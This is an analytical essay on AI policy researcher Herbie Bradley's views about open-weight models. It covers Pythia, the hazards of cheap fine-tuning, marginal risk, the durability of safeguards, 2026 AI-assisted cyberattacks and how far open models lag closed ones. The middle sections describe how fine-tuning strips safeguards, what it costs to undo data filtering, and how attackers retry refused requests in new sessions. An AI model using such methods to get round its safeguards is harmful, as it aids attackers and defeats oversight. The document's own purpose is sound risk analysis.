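# Herbie Bradley on the risks and benefits of open-weight AI models

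## Bradley's work in open research and the benefits he sees in released models

Herbie Bradley is an AI policy researcher who helped build language models and release them for free at EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. He then joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which tests leading companies' models for dangerous abilities. While there, he co-wrote a paper on the harm people could do with models that anyone can download. He has written little about whether developers should publish their models, and mostly with co-authors, so his own views take some care to work out.

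### What it means to publish a model's weights

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Anyone who has the file of weights and some fairly standard code to run it has the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023), which Bradley co-wrote at the institute, uses the term "downloadable model". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only by sending text to the developer's service and getting text back.

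A company that offers a model as a service can log requests, filter answers, suspend accounts or replace the model with a newer one, but it can't do any of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages of running a model locally: sensitive data stays private, the version changes only when the user changes it, and the user can fine-tune without restriction. Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller dataset to change its skills or behaviour, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. A researcher who has the weights can also record the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer, or alter some of them to see how its behaviour changes. Neither is possible through a service that returns only text.

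The same freedom also helps people with bad intentions. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a malicious user can adapt a local copy and generate harmful material unmonitored. The developer also cannot recall a released model, because it has no list of the downloaded copies and no way to delete them. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a year later, releasing a corrected version leaves the old copies unchanged.

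The difference between "open-weight" and "open-source" models matters for Bradley's own work. People often say "open source" when they mean "open weight", but a developer can publish a model's weights while keeping its training data and training code secret. EleutherAI published all three.

### EleutherAI, and then government

Bradley worked at EleutherAI and CarperAI in 2022 and 2023, according to his personal website. CarperAI was a lab within EleutherAI that worked on training models using people's judgements of their answers. Bradley supervised volunteers there building OpenELM, a tool that combines language models with evolutionary algorithms to generate varied training data. In summer 2023 he joined the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the institute's own history, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which launched at the Bletchley Park summit that year and later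 renamed itself the AI Security Institute. Bradley stayed until October 2024. He helped to build the team and organise the summit, advised on policy and researched how to test frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. He now advises governments, think tanks and early-stage startups, and describes himself as a final-year doctoral student at Cambridge. He started his blog, AI Pathways, in January 2025.

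Bradley's earliest text that bears on openness is about how to run a research group. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes an organisation that began in July 2020 to make a public replica of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Its early members, mostly software engineers and hobbyists, wanted a model of that strength to be open to public study, partly so that its dangers "would not be hidden behind closed doors".

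For Phang and four colleagues, doing research wholly in public requires more than publishing results. EleutherAI ran on a chat server that anyone could join, with no formal membership and almost no private channels. Visitors could follow project planning, failed experiments and arguments over code as they happened, and could join in. Phang and colleagues contrast this with two other open groups, BigScience, which coordinated its work on an invitation-only server, and LAION, which did much of its research in private before showing it.

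They credit this arrangement with several benefits. Researchers elsewhere who were stuck on similar problems offered suggestions. People shared negative results, which academic papers tend to leave out. Newcomers could read a project's history and start contributing quickly, and the co-authors had seen people with little background in computer science leading projects within weeks. As an example of ideas building on each other, they cite VQGAN-CLIP, a text-to-image program that a member shared as an editable notebook and that others soon turned into many improved variants. They also point to the group's GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX models, each the largest public English model of its type when released, as well as a large training dataset called the Pile and a widely used testing toolkit.

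This is testimony from insiders, who call part of it anecdotal. They had no comparable group working in private, and several companies donated computing to EleutherAI, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from openness. They do acknowledge that volunteers drifted away and that other labs could take ideas from the public channels and publish first.

The paper discusses danger only briefly. Phang and colleagues accept that some research does more harm than good once it is public. They gave "serious consideration" to the release of major models and datasets, but could not vet every conversation in the same way and relied on community norms instead. That is a thin safeguard for a group whose own paper mentions "catastrophic or even existential risks". They also state that their subject is open collaboration, not the models that come out of it. The paper therefore does not make Bradley's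 case for publishing weights, though the remark about closed doors comes close. Even so, Chan and colleagues, a year later, cite the 2022 paper among works holding that open study of failures is the best route to safe AI.

### What outsiders learned from Pythia

A better argument for release comes from a project Bradley worked on. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), with Bradley fourth of thirteen authors, published sixteen language models built for scientists to study. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (another word for weights). The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate passages removed.

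Two features set the family apart from other public models of the time. First, the team saved each model 154 times, once at the start of training, ten times in the first 512 steps, and then after every thousand steps, for a total of nearly 2,500 snapshots across the family. Second, every model trained on a given version of the data received it in exactly the same order, and the team released a tool for reconstructing that order. Outsiders can therefore determine exactly what text a model had been trained on at any snapshot.

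This made it possible to test whether a passage's position in the training data affects how likely a language model is to memorize it. Models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains private information. To test the effect of position, a researcher has to know where each passage fell in the training sequence and check which ones the model can reproduce. Biderman and colleagues found that position made no difference. Memorized passages were spread along the sequence much as a Poisson process would scatter them, at random and at a steady average rate. A developer therefore can't protect sensitive text by placing it early in the sequence and relying on later training to erase it.

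They also took a snapshot from late in training, changed most of the pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and retrained the last 7% or 21% of the run. The resulting models showed less gender bias on a benchmark designed to measure it. In another experiment, they found that from about 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more did better on tasks whose key terms were frequent in the data. This pattern was largely absent from the smaller models.

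Other researchers used the Pythia models. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), the team says it chose them because one alternative family had slightly different training data from model to model, another had no partly trained versions, and some models in a third had only three. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used Pythia models of eight sizes, at eighteen points in training, to track how models learn to repeat earlier text exactly.

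This supports publishing weights in general less than it might seem. None of the three experiments in the Pythia paper would have been possible with the final weights alone, because all of them needed the data and most also needed the snapshots. A company that releases only a finished model gives researchers much less than EleutherAI did. Pythia was also not a frontier model. Biderman and colleagues chose consistency over performance wherever the two conflicted, and Pythia's scientific value did not depend on it being especially capable. It is therefore still an open question whether researchers need the weights of the strongest models for this sort of work.

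### Three benefits, and whether they need published weights

The fullest list of benefits in anything Bradley has written or co-written is in a short section of a paper by Chan, Bradley and two others. The paper mainly argues that cheaper fine-tuning makes released models more hazardous, and the benefits it lists are specifically those of accessible fine-tuning.

They first argue that academics and independent researchers need to fine-tune models to understand them and make them safer, and that lower costs let poorer labs take part. They give the example of the "reversal curse", in which a model fine-tuned on statements of the form "B is A" often fails to infer that A is B.

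The obvious alternative is supervised access, also called structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders work with the model under conditions. Chan and colleagues cite Toby Shevlane's work on the idea and a report by Elizabeth Seger and others on safer ways to get the benefits of open release. Their own example, the reversal curse experiment, does not really count against supervised access, because it requires fine-tuning, and as they acknowledge, some companies already let customers fine-tune closed models.

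The AI Safety Institute's work shows how much researchers can learn from supervised access to models. While Bradley was there, the institute reported that it had begun testing advanced systems for harmful capabilities before their deployment. Two years later, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that this kind of work had recently shown that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. The public could learn this without anyone publishing model weights, and research on Pythia would not have revealed it.

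But supervised access depends on the developer's consent. In his AI Pathways essay *AI Strategy for a New American President* (2025), Bradley writes of the testing commitments companies made at the international summits, one of which he helped organise, that "there is nothing binding here". The commitments only make it politically harder to refuse. He also predicted that testing before deployment would no longer be central to US policy under the new administration. A researcher who relies on a company's goodwill can lose access halfway through a project, and so can anyone who later tries to check the result.

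Supervised access also depends on whom a developer would let in. An institute with government backing can pass a vetting process, and perhaps a well-known university can too. The hobbyists whom Phang and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper, who have no degree in the field and no institution behind them, probably could not. If their contributions are as valuable as Phang and colleagues maintain, their exclusion is the strongest research argument for release, though Chan and colleagues do not make it. Supervised access seems good enough, and often better, for measuring what the most capable models can do, but published weights have a real advantage for studying how models work and for letting outsiders check the results.

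The next benefit on the list is adaptation to uses that the original developer would never get round to. Chan and colleagues give the example of minority languages. A company is unlikely to produce versions of its model for hundreds of languages, but volunteers could fine-tune a downloaded model for their own. Adaptation also bears on competition, because it affects who can build a product and on whose terms. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) makes the commercial case that startups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to one.

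A fine-tuning service could meet some of this need. The volunteers could upload their texts and pay for the training, but they would have to keep paying, accept the company's rules on what they may train, and risk losing their fine-tuned model if the company retired the one it was based on. These are serious drawbacks for a community that wants a lasting tool in its own language. A hospital or ministry that may not send its data outside might be unable to use the service at all unless the company agreed to install the model on the customer's own machines.

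Running a model with published weights also costs money. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before the servers. Fine-tuning it in full takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or around forty such chips. Volunteers can rent hardware, use cheaper methods that adjust only a small share of the weights, or start from a smaller model. Solaiman and colleagues note that the smallest versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model run on a personal computer. Most of the people Chan and colleagues have in mind therefore get this benefit from small and medium-sized open models.

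The last benefit is a check on concentrated power, an argument the paper takes from the programmer Jeremy Howard. Chan and colleagues write that if nothing is done, rich companies and states will adapt the best models to their own ends and might use them to shape what the public believes. Broad access could let civil society build its own models, for instance to check facts in the media.

Supervised access can hardly address the worry that a few organisations control the technology, because those same organisations can withdraw permission from anyone who becomes inconvenient. Publishing weights does nothing about control of the chips, and it helps only to the extent that the published models are close in ability to the ones their developers keep. A fact-checking group may manage well with a model a year behind the best, but a group trying to counter a state's propaganda may not. Chan and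 colleagues say only that broader access "may" prevent dangerous imbalances, and they cite work by David Gray Widder and others arguing that openness as companies now practise it does not deliver democratic access.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes an industry version of the competition argument, likening open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which others could study and improve and which now supports most of the internet. Phang and colleagues drew on the same history, with Linux as their example, but they were comparing ways of working. The comparison suits their purpose better, because nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a bug. In the Pythia experiments, the accompanying data and snapshots provided much of what a programmer gets from source code.

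Bradley has said much less about release in his solo writing. In the January 2025 essay he describes a conflict within the incoming Trump administration between people who wanted tight security around model weights and people, including David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who wanted to promote open source. He sees "good arguments" for the second camp because he expects AI capabilities to spread regardless. He strongly believes the two views can be combined, and hopes to explain how in a future piece. The newsletter directory Reletter lists only two issues of the blog *AI Pathways*: that essay and *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025), a forecast that sets out no policy on release. *The Great Refactor*, which he published in August 2025 for the Institute for Progress, is about open-source software rather than model weights, and proposes using AI to rewrite vulnerable code in a safer programming language.

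## The argument that cheap fine-tuning makes released models more hazardous

The main case for caution that Bradley co-wrote is in the same 2023 paper as the list of benefits, written with Alan Chan, Ben Bucknall and David Krueger. Chan and Bucknall were the lead authors, and no argument in the paper is attributed specifically to Bradley. Chan and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is getting cheaper, that people are finding ways to share the remaining cost, and that both trends make published weights more hazardous. A model can therefore become more hazardous after its release, because anyone with an old copy can apply a new technique to it.

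### How fine-tuning became cheaper

The most striking saving they describe comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, whereas LoRA leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 10,000, to something like 17 million, and the result appeared to perform about as well as full fine-tuning. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight less precisely, much like rounding 3.14159 to 3.1. Combining it with LoRA cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. If the same saving held for Llama 3.1 405B, which takes around forty high-end chips to fine-tune in full, about three would be enough.

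These figures are from 2023. Chan and colleagues also expected training data to get cheaper, because a strong model can write examples for a weaker one. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether training on these examples improved the weaker model's abilities or only its style.

Groups can also share the cost of training, which may raise the total but leaves each participant paying only a small part. Decentralised training spreads the work over many computers in different places, joined by slow connections. In one experiment the network was 100 times slower than a data centre's, yet training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Another method is to merge models that different people have fine-tuned from the same original. If one group teaches its copy a language and another teaches its copy a task, the merged model can do the task in that language.

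### From cheaper fine-tuning to more attacks

Chan and colleagues imagine all the small non-state groups that would like to carry out an attack. Each group weighs what it could gain against the money and effort required and the chance of failure or arrest. Cheaper fine-tuning reduces these obstacles, because a model adapted to the purpose can help people through steps they would otherwise get wrong. Most groups still won't act, but some that had found an attack not quite worthwhile now will.

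Cost sharing also makes oversight harder. If many more people can build capable models, somebody has to test many more models for dangerous abilities. Good tests are slow and may require hiring experts in several fields. It would be hard to make a scattered and perhaps anonymous group of developers pay for them, and an independent testing body might not keep up. Chan and colleagues admit that merging models on the scale they have in mind is "highly speculative".

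The number of modified models has grown. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. But removing safeguards is so cheap that these people did not need to pool their computers, so falling costs alone seem enough to produce the oversight problem.

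Chan and colleagues respond in an appendix to the objection that defenders can fine-tune models too. They treat the benefit of an attack as fixed, since it depends on the attackers' motives, and consider only how the money, expertise and risk involved change. A model can help an attacker even if it fills only small gaps in knowledge, because past attacks have failed over minor omissions. Asking a model is also safer than approaching a human expert, who might go to the police. Cheaper fine-tuning directly helps groups that lack money for computing. Groups that lack expertise can use free software and tutorials for the code, so they mostly need training data. Removing safeguards doesn't require rare data, but adding a new ability might, and some practical know-how isn't written down anywhere.

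Among defenders, they consider states, which deter attackers by identifying and punishing them. They think identifying an attacker is hard mainly because states lack sensors in the right places, and a state that needs more data processing can already afford it. Punishment often fails because the attacker is in another country. Cheaper fine-tuning helps with neither problem, so they conclude that attackers gain more from it than defenders.

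The argument's weakest premise is that defence means catching and punishing people. In the main text Chan and colleagues also mention monitoring attackers and preventing attacks, but the appendix hardly considers prevention. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its software protects itself without having to identify anyone. Its budget is also far smaller than a state's, so cheap tools could matter as much to it as to the attacker. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described this effect in November 2026. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", and noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). His main message was still a warning, and the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions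 that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. The premise probably holds up better for the physical attacks Chan and colleagues had in mind, because software updates don't protect people from those.

They acknowledged other limits and wrote that the hazards "have not yet materialized". The models of 2023 did not seem useful for their example, so they applied the argument mainly to the next generation. They did not know whether attackers could find suitable training data, or how the balance between offence and defence would change as models improved.

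The caveat about usefulness is now the most dated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models would help. But filters, a common safeguard on closed models, would offer no protection once the weights were public.

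### Hazard is only one part of risk

Even if every step of this argument is right, its conclusion is only about hazard, which is one of the three factors that Chan and colleagues multiply to define risk. Hazard is the severity and prevalence of sources of harm, exposure is how exposed people are to them, and vulnerability is how susceptible people are to the damage. For reasons of length, they analysed only hazard and left exposure and vulnerability for future work.

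The hazard can double without raising the expected loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on a country's clinics, and each would cost £50,000 if it succeeded. The hazard is £50 million a year. Half of the attempts reach a clinic's systems, so exposure is 0.5, and a fifth of those succeed, so vulnerability is 0.2. The expected loss is £50 million × 0.5 × 0.2, or £5 million. Cheap fine-tuning then doubles the number of attempts, which raises the hazard to £100 million. Meanwhile, the clinics' software suppliers use similar models to find and repair flaws, so only a tenth of the attempts that reach a clinic's systems now succeed. The expected loss is £100 million × 0.5 × 0.1, which is still £5 million.

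The hazard has doubled, but the clinics are no worse off because their vulnerability has halved. If the suppliers had cut the success rate only to 15%, the loss would have risen to £7.5 million. We can't tell from the 2023 paper which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between software, which suppliers can patch in days, and most other targets.

### What a release adds to existing risk

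In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. If an open model gives an attacker only what a search engine would, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answer looks alarming. Stella Biderman, one of the co-authors, worked with Bradley on Pythia, and Chan and colleagues thank her for feedback.

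Their test has six steps. It appeared after the 2023 paper, which they did not assess, but applying it is straightforward:

| Step in the test | What Chan and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat: who would do what, and how | Small non-state groups, with a fine-tuned model coaching them through an attack |
| Describe the risk that exists without open models | Past failures and some public information, but no estimate of how often groups try or succeed |
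| Describe existing defences | Mainly states' ability to trace and punish attackers |
| Show evidence of marginal risk | An argument about costs, with no experiment |
| Ask how easily defenders could respond | Ideas for models that resist fine-tuning, and a mention of automated flaw-finding |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | A clear account of both |

The most important missing experiment would compare people who have a fine-tuned open model with similar people who have only a search engine or only a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone, but the models tested are now old. Chan and colleagues briefly discuss closed models. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to fine-tune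 one of its models, and beginners found this service easier than fine-tuning a model themselves. OpenAI could check the training data for signs of misuse, though Chan and colleagues cite evidence that such checks may be easy to evade. They still judged fine-tuning a downloaded model to be more powerful, for good and for harm.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They took this as a gap in the evidence, not as proof that the studies were wrong. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

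Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases. They found the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers searching for software flaws already had good tools, and defenders could use the models too. With images, anyone could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, share the tuned model with people who had no technical skill, and run it on a laptop or even a phone. Chan and colleagues never mention this harm, but it supports their 2023 argument better than anything in their paper, because it arises through the mechanism they describe and Kapoor and colleagues could point to actual victims.

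The test has limits, some of which its designers acknowledge. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. It can also mislead over a series of releases, because if each developer compares a new model with the open models already available, each increase in risk may look small even as the total grows.

### How long safeguards last

Chan and colleagues hoped for technical remedies. One was to train a model so that adapting it to a harmful task would be as hard as training a new one from scratch, and a small proof of concept already existed. Another was to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, for instance by taking it out of the training data. Researchers have since tested both ideas.

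Fine-tuning can quickly undo the safeguards that developers add after the main training. Casper and colleagues measure durability in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights in response to a batch of examples. Developers of a defence often report that it withstands thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps and many fail within dozens. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to undo its safeguards by fine-tuning before release.

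Filtering the training data works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the main experiment at EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute, both of which Bradley had left by then. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using the same design as the Pythia model of that size. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in some versions, a second program that checked whether a flagged document was about the subject. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

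The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder version of a test of threat-related biology, with no loss of general knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. But if the questioner pasted in a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it as well as any other model. Adding circuit-breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and pasted passages together.

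Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that an attack using ten thousand steps of fine-tuning takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, or roughly $50. They ran a similar experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost $47 to $79 even for their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, though the cost rose with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that the advantage of filtering over removing knowledge afterwards also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the best kind of filtering took 13 times as much data to undo as the later removal did.

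Newer methods may raise the cost further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also suppressed the subject during training. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to catch up as a model trained with filtering alone. If that ratio carried over to the models of O'Brien and colleagues, which nobody has shown, a $50 fine-tuning attack would cost about $1,000, an amount most groups capable of planning a serious attack could afford.

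Computing cost is therefore unlikely to stop anyone. The remaining obstacle is the supply of training data, which Chan and colleagues were unsure about. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of specialist text that researchers have to apply for. Maiwald and colleagues warn that their $50 estimate assumes the attacker already has something similar and knows how to use it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this is.

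Marginal risk depends heavily on whether a model already has dangerous knowledge. If it does and merely refuses to share it, a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning gives an attacker access to all of it. The attacker gets much less from a model that never learned the subject, because somebody has to find the documents first, and a person who has found them could also just read them. The model then only helps with understanding and combining them, though that may still be valuable to a novice.

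### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Early evidence from real attacks only partly fits the 2023 argument. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers using security-testing software that lets a model search a target's systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human direction. The attackers paired this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that run as a service. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers took control of systems at others.

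This makes part of Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 findings out of date, since they knew of no case then in which criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. AI has clearly made attacks faster and cheaper than they were with older tools. Whether open models add much beyond closed ones is harder to tell, because the NCSC named both sources but did not say how many attackers used each. Withholding open models would prevent few attacks if most attackers who use them could switch to resold access at a similar price, but more if that access is scarce or unreliable. A company can also cut off a reseller it notices, but it cannot cut off a downloaded copy of an open model.

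Fine-tuning hardly appears in these accounts. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's were easy to overcome, and that an attacker whose request was refused could start a new session and try again. Perfect resistance to fine-tuning would not have stopped this. Filtering the training data may not help much either, since breaking into a system and defending it require largely the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem.

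Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency believes that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. In terms of the 2023 formula, hazard has risen and vulnerability could fall a long way, but only if organisations that have put off repairs for years now make them faster than attackers can find the gaps.

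## The argument that AI capabilities will spread anyway

A developer who withholds a dangerous model achieves little if somebody else publishes an equally capable one a few months later. Bradley comes closest to making this argument in *Glimpses of AI Progress*, the second of his two AI Pathways essays, where he predicts that AI "will eventually diffuse widely". He also says that a shortage of chips, or AI that speeds up AI research, could keep the strongest capabilities in a few hands for some time.

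### Why Bradley expects cheap models to catch up

Bradley's forecast rests mainly on distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one so that it keeps much of the larger model's ability. Companies use the large model to write training examples for the small one and to score its attempts. They have a strong incentive to do this because large models are expensive to run, and Bradley thought Google and OpenAI were already doing it. He was struck by how much ability fits into a small file, and writes that Google's small Gemma 3 models would have shocked the researchers of 2021. Laboratories behind the frontier can use the same methods, so they also end up with cheap, capable models, but later.

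Bradley adds that most valuable tasks have a fixed difficulty. His example is the work of a junior analyst at an investment bank. At first only the best and most expensive models can do it. Distillation and better chips then lower the price until a cheap model can do it too. By then the best models are attempting much harder work, but a bank that only needs the analyst's work has no reason to pay for them. Bradley expects this to continue until cheap models can do nearly all economically valuable tasks, though he thinks tasks whose results are hard to check will take longer.

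Bradley applies the same reasoning to agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without supervision. He expects the best closed agents to stay well ahead in how long they can work reliably, but he thinks open-source agents will eventually also be good enough to serve as a "drop in remote worker", a system that can take over a job done at a computer.

Later measurements mostly support Bradley on cost. *Open-weight models*, a list of results from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less. Training has also become cheaper. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, scored within a point of xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. The group estimates that DeepSeek used less than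 a hundredth of the training computation. It labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but even a tenth would be a large reduction in five months.

It is reasonable to assume that the difficulty of a bank's paperwork stays fixed, but the assumption is weaker for tasks that involve an opponent. A cheap model that can break into a hospital's network today may fail next year if the hospital has used a stronger model to repair its software. The outcome of such a contest depends on the gap between the two sides' models, while for a fixed task all that matters is when the cheap model becomes good enough. Growing a known pathogen is closer to a fixed task, because it gets no harder as frontier models improve.

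### What the forecast implies for publishing weights

Bradley is forecasting that AI capabilities will spread, not recommending that developers publish weights. In his earlier AI Pathways essay, *AI Strategy for a New American President*, he calls the spread of frontier capabilities likely inevitable but still favours "securitization", by which he means protecting companies' weights and trade secrets from theft, particularly by foreign states. He concedes that this achieves much less when China and open-source developers are close behind, but his "personal intuition" is that it is still very valuable because it leaves the United States more options in the long run. He also thought the government might restrict the export of some weights so that those models could run only in American data centres.

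The forecast that capabilities will spread also does not by itself justify releasing weights, because capabilities can spread from one company to another without any of them publishing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba published a large Qwen model in July 2025 but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed the following spring.

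The strongest open-weight models in the 2026 comparisons come from a handful of Chinese companies, chiefly Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If these companies stopped publishing, rival laboratories would still have similar models, but volunteers and small criminal groups would not. No single developer can stop the spread of downloadable models, but this holds only while another developer near the frontier chooses to publish. The forecast leaves open what would happen if several developers stopped publishing or a government forced them to stop.

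### What weights are worth without chips

Bradley expected a shortage of compute to hold agents back for a couple of years. In AI Pathways, he imagines an agent that can do many office tasks that take a person an hour, built on a model about the size of DeepSeek's R1. Such a model needs at least a full server of eight high-end chips, which he prices at $300,000. He estimates that the Nvidia H100 chips in the United States in 2025 could run about 125,000 of these agents around the clock. At eight chips per agent, that is a million chips. If compression shrank the model to fit on one chip, the same chips could run about a million agents.

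He similarly estimates that Stargate, OpenAI's planned $500 billion data-centre project, could run about 3.1 million agents by 2029, or 25 million if each used only one chip. At $300,000 per server, however, $500 billion would buy only about 1.7 million servers. He therefore seems to assume that hardware will cost roughly half as much by then.

Bradley calls these numbers "a very loose lower bound" because they leave out batching, in which a server works on many requests at once. Much of the work of running a large model is fetching its weights from memory, and a chip can use each weight it fetches for many requests in little more time than it takes for one. The real number of agents could therefore be many times higher.

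Batching and compression help large owners of chips as much as small ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, a hobbyist has one, and compression cuts the number of chips needed to run an agent from eight to one. The company goes from 12,500 agents to 100,000, and the hobbyist goes from none to one. That one agent may be worth a great deal to the hobbyist, but the company can still do 100,000 times as much work. Published weights give people access to the same skill but not the same capacity to use it. This weakens the hope, listed by Chan and colleagues as a benefit, that broad access would prevent dangerous concentrations of power.

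A shortage of chips gives less reassurance about misuse, because a single attack may need little computing power, which an attacker can rent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of one long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, at about $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's closed Opus models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the newer GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A shortage would hardly affect a group trying to break into one company, though it would hinder someone trying to run a hundred thousand agents all year.

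Compute also matters to Bradley's view of China. In the earlier AI Pathways essay, he expected the Trump administration to keep and probably tighten its chip export controls to slow Chinese development. He thought their success would depend on how well several agencies worked together, and suggested sending staff from the government's new efficiency team to help the bureau that enforces them. *Glimpses of AI Progress* ends by promising a sequel arguing that compute is the key lever in the competition with China, but Reletter lists no such issue. One way to reconcile his views is that anyone can copy weights, while chips are hard to make and easier to control, but he has not made that argument.

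American chip policy has had mixed results so far. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese companies have still produced the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the American frontier.

### How far behind open models are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag had averaged three months since the start of 2023. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average for that year at four months.

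To get the newer figure, the group's researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The scores are uncertain, so they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous rule. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

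Government testers compare particular models instead. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and several closed models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from ones that a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need a decade of experience. The models had five attempts at each. AISI also ran them through simulated company networks, including the 32-step attack that The Star reported on. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed the same model on cybersecurity and across a wider range of subjects. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. They reached different answers about a single model released in June 2026:

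| Who compared GLM-5.2 | On what | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

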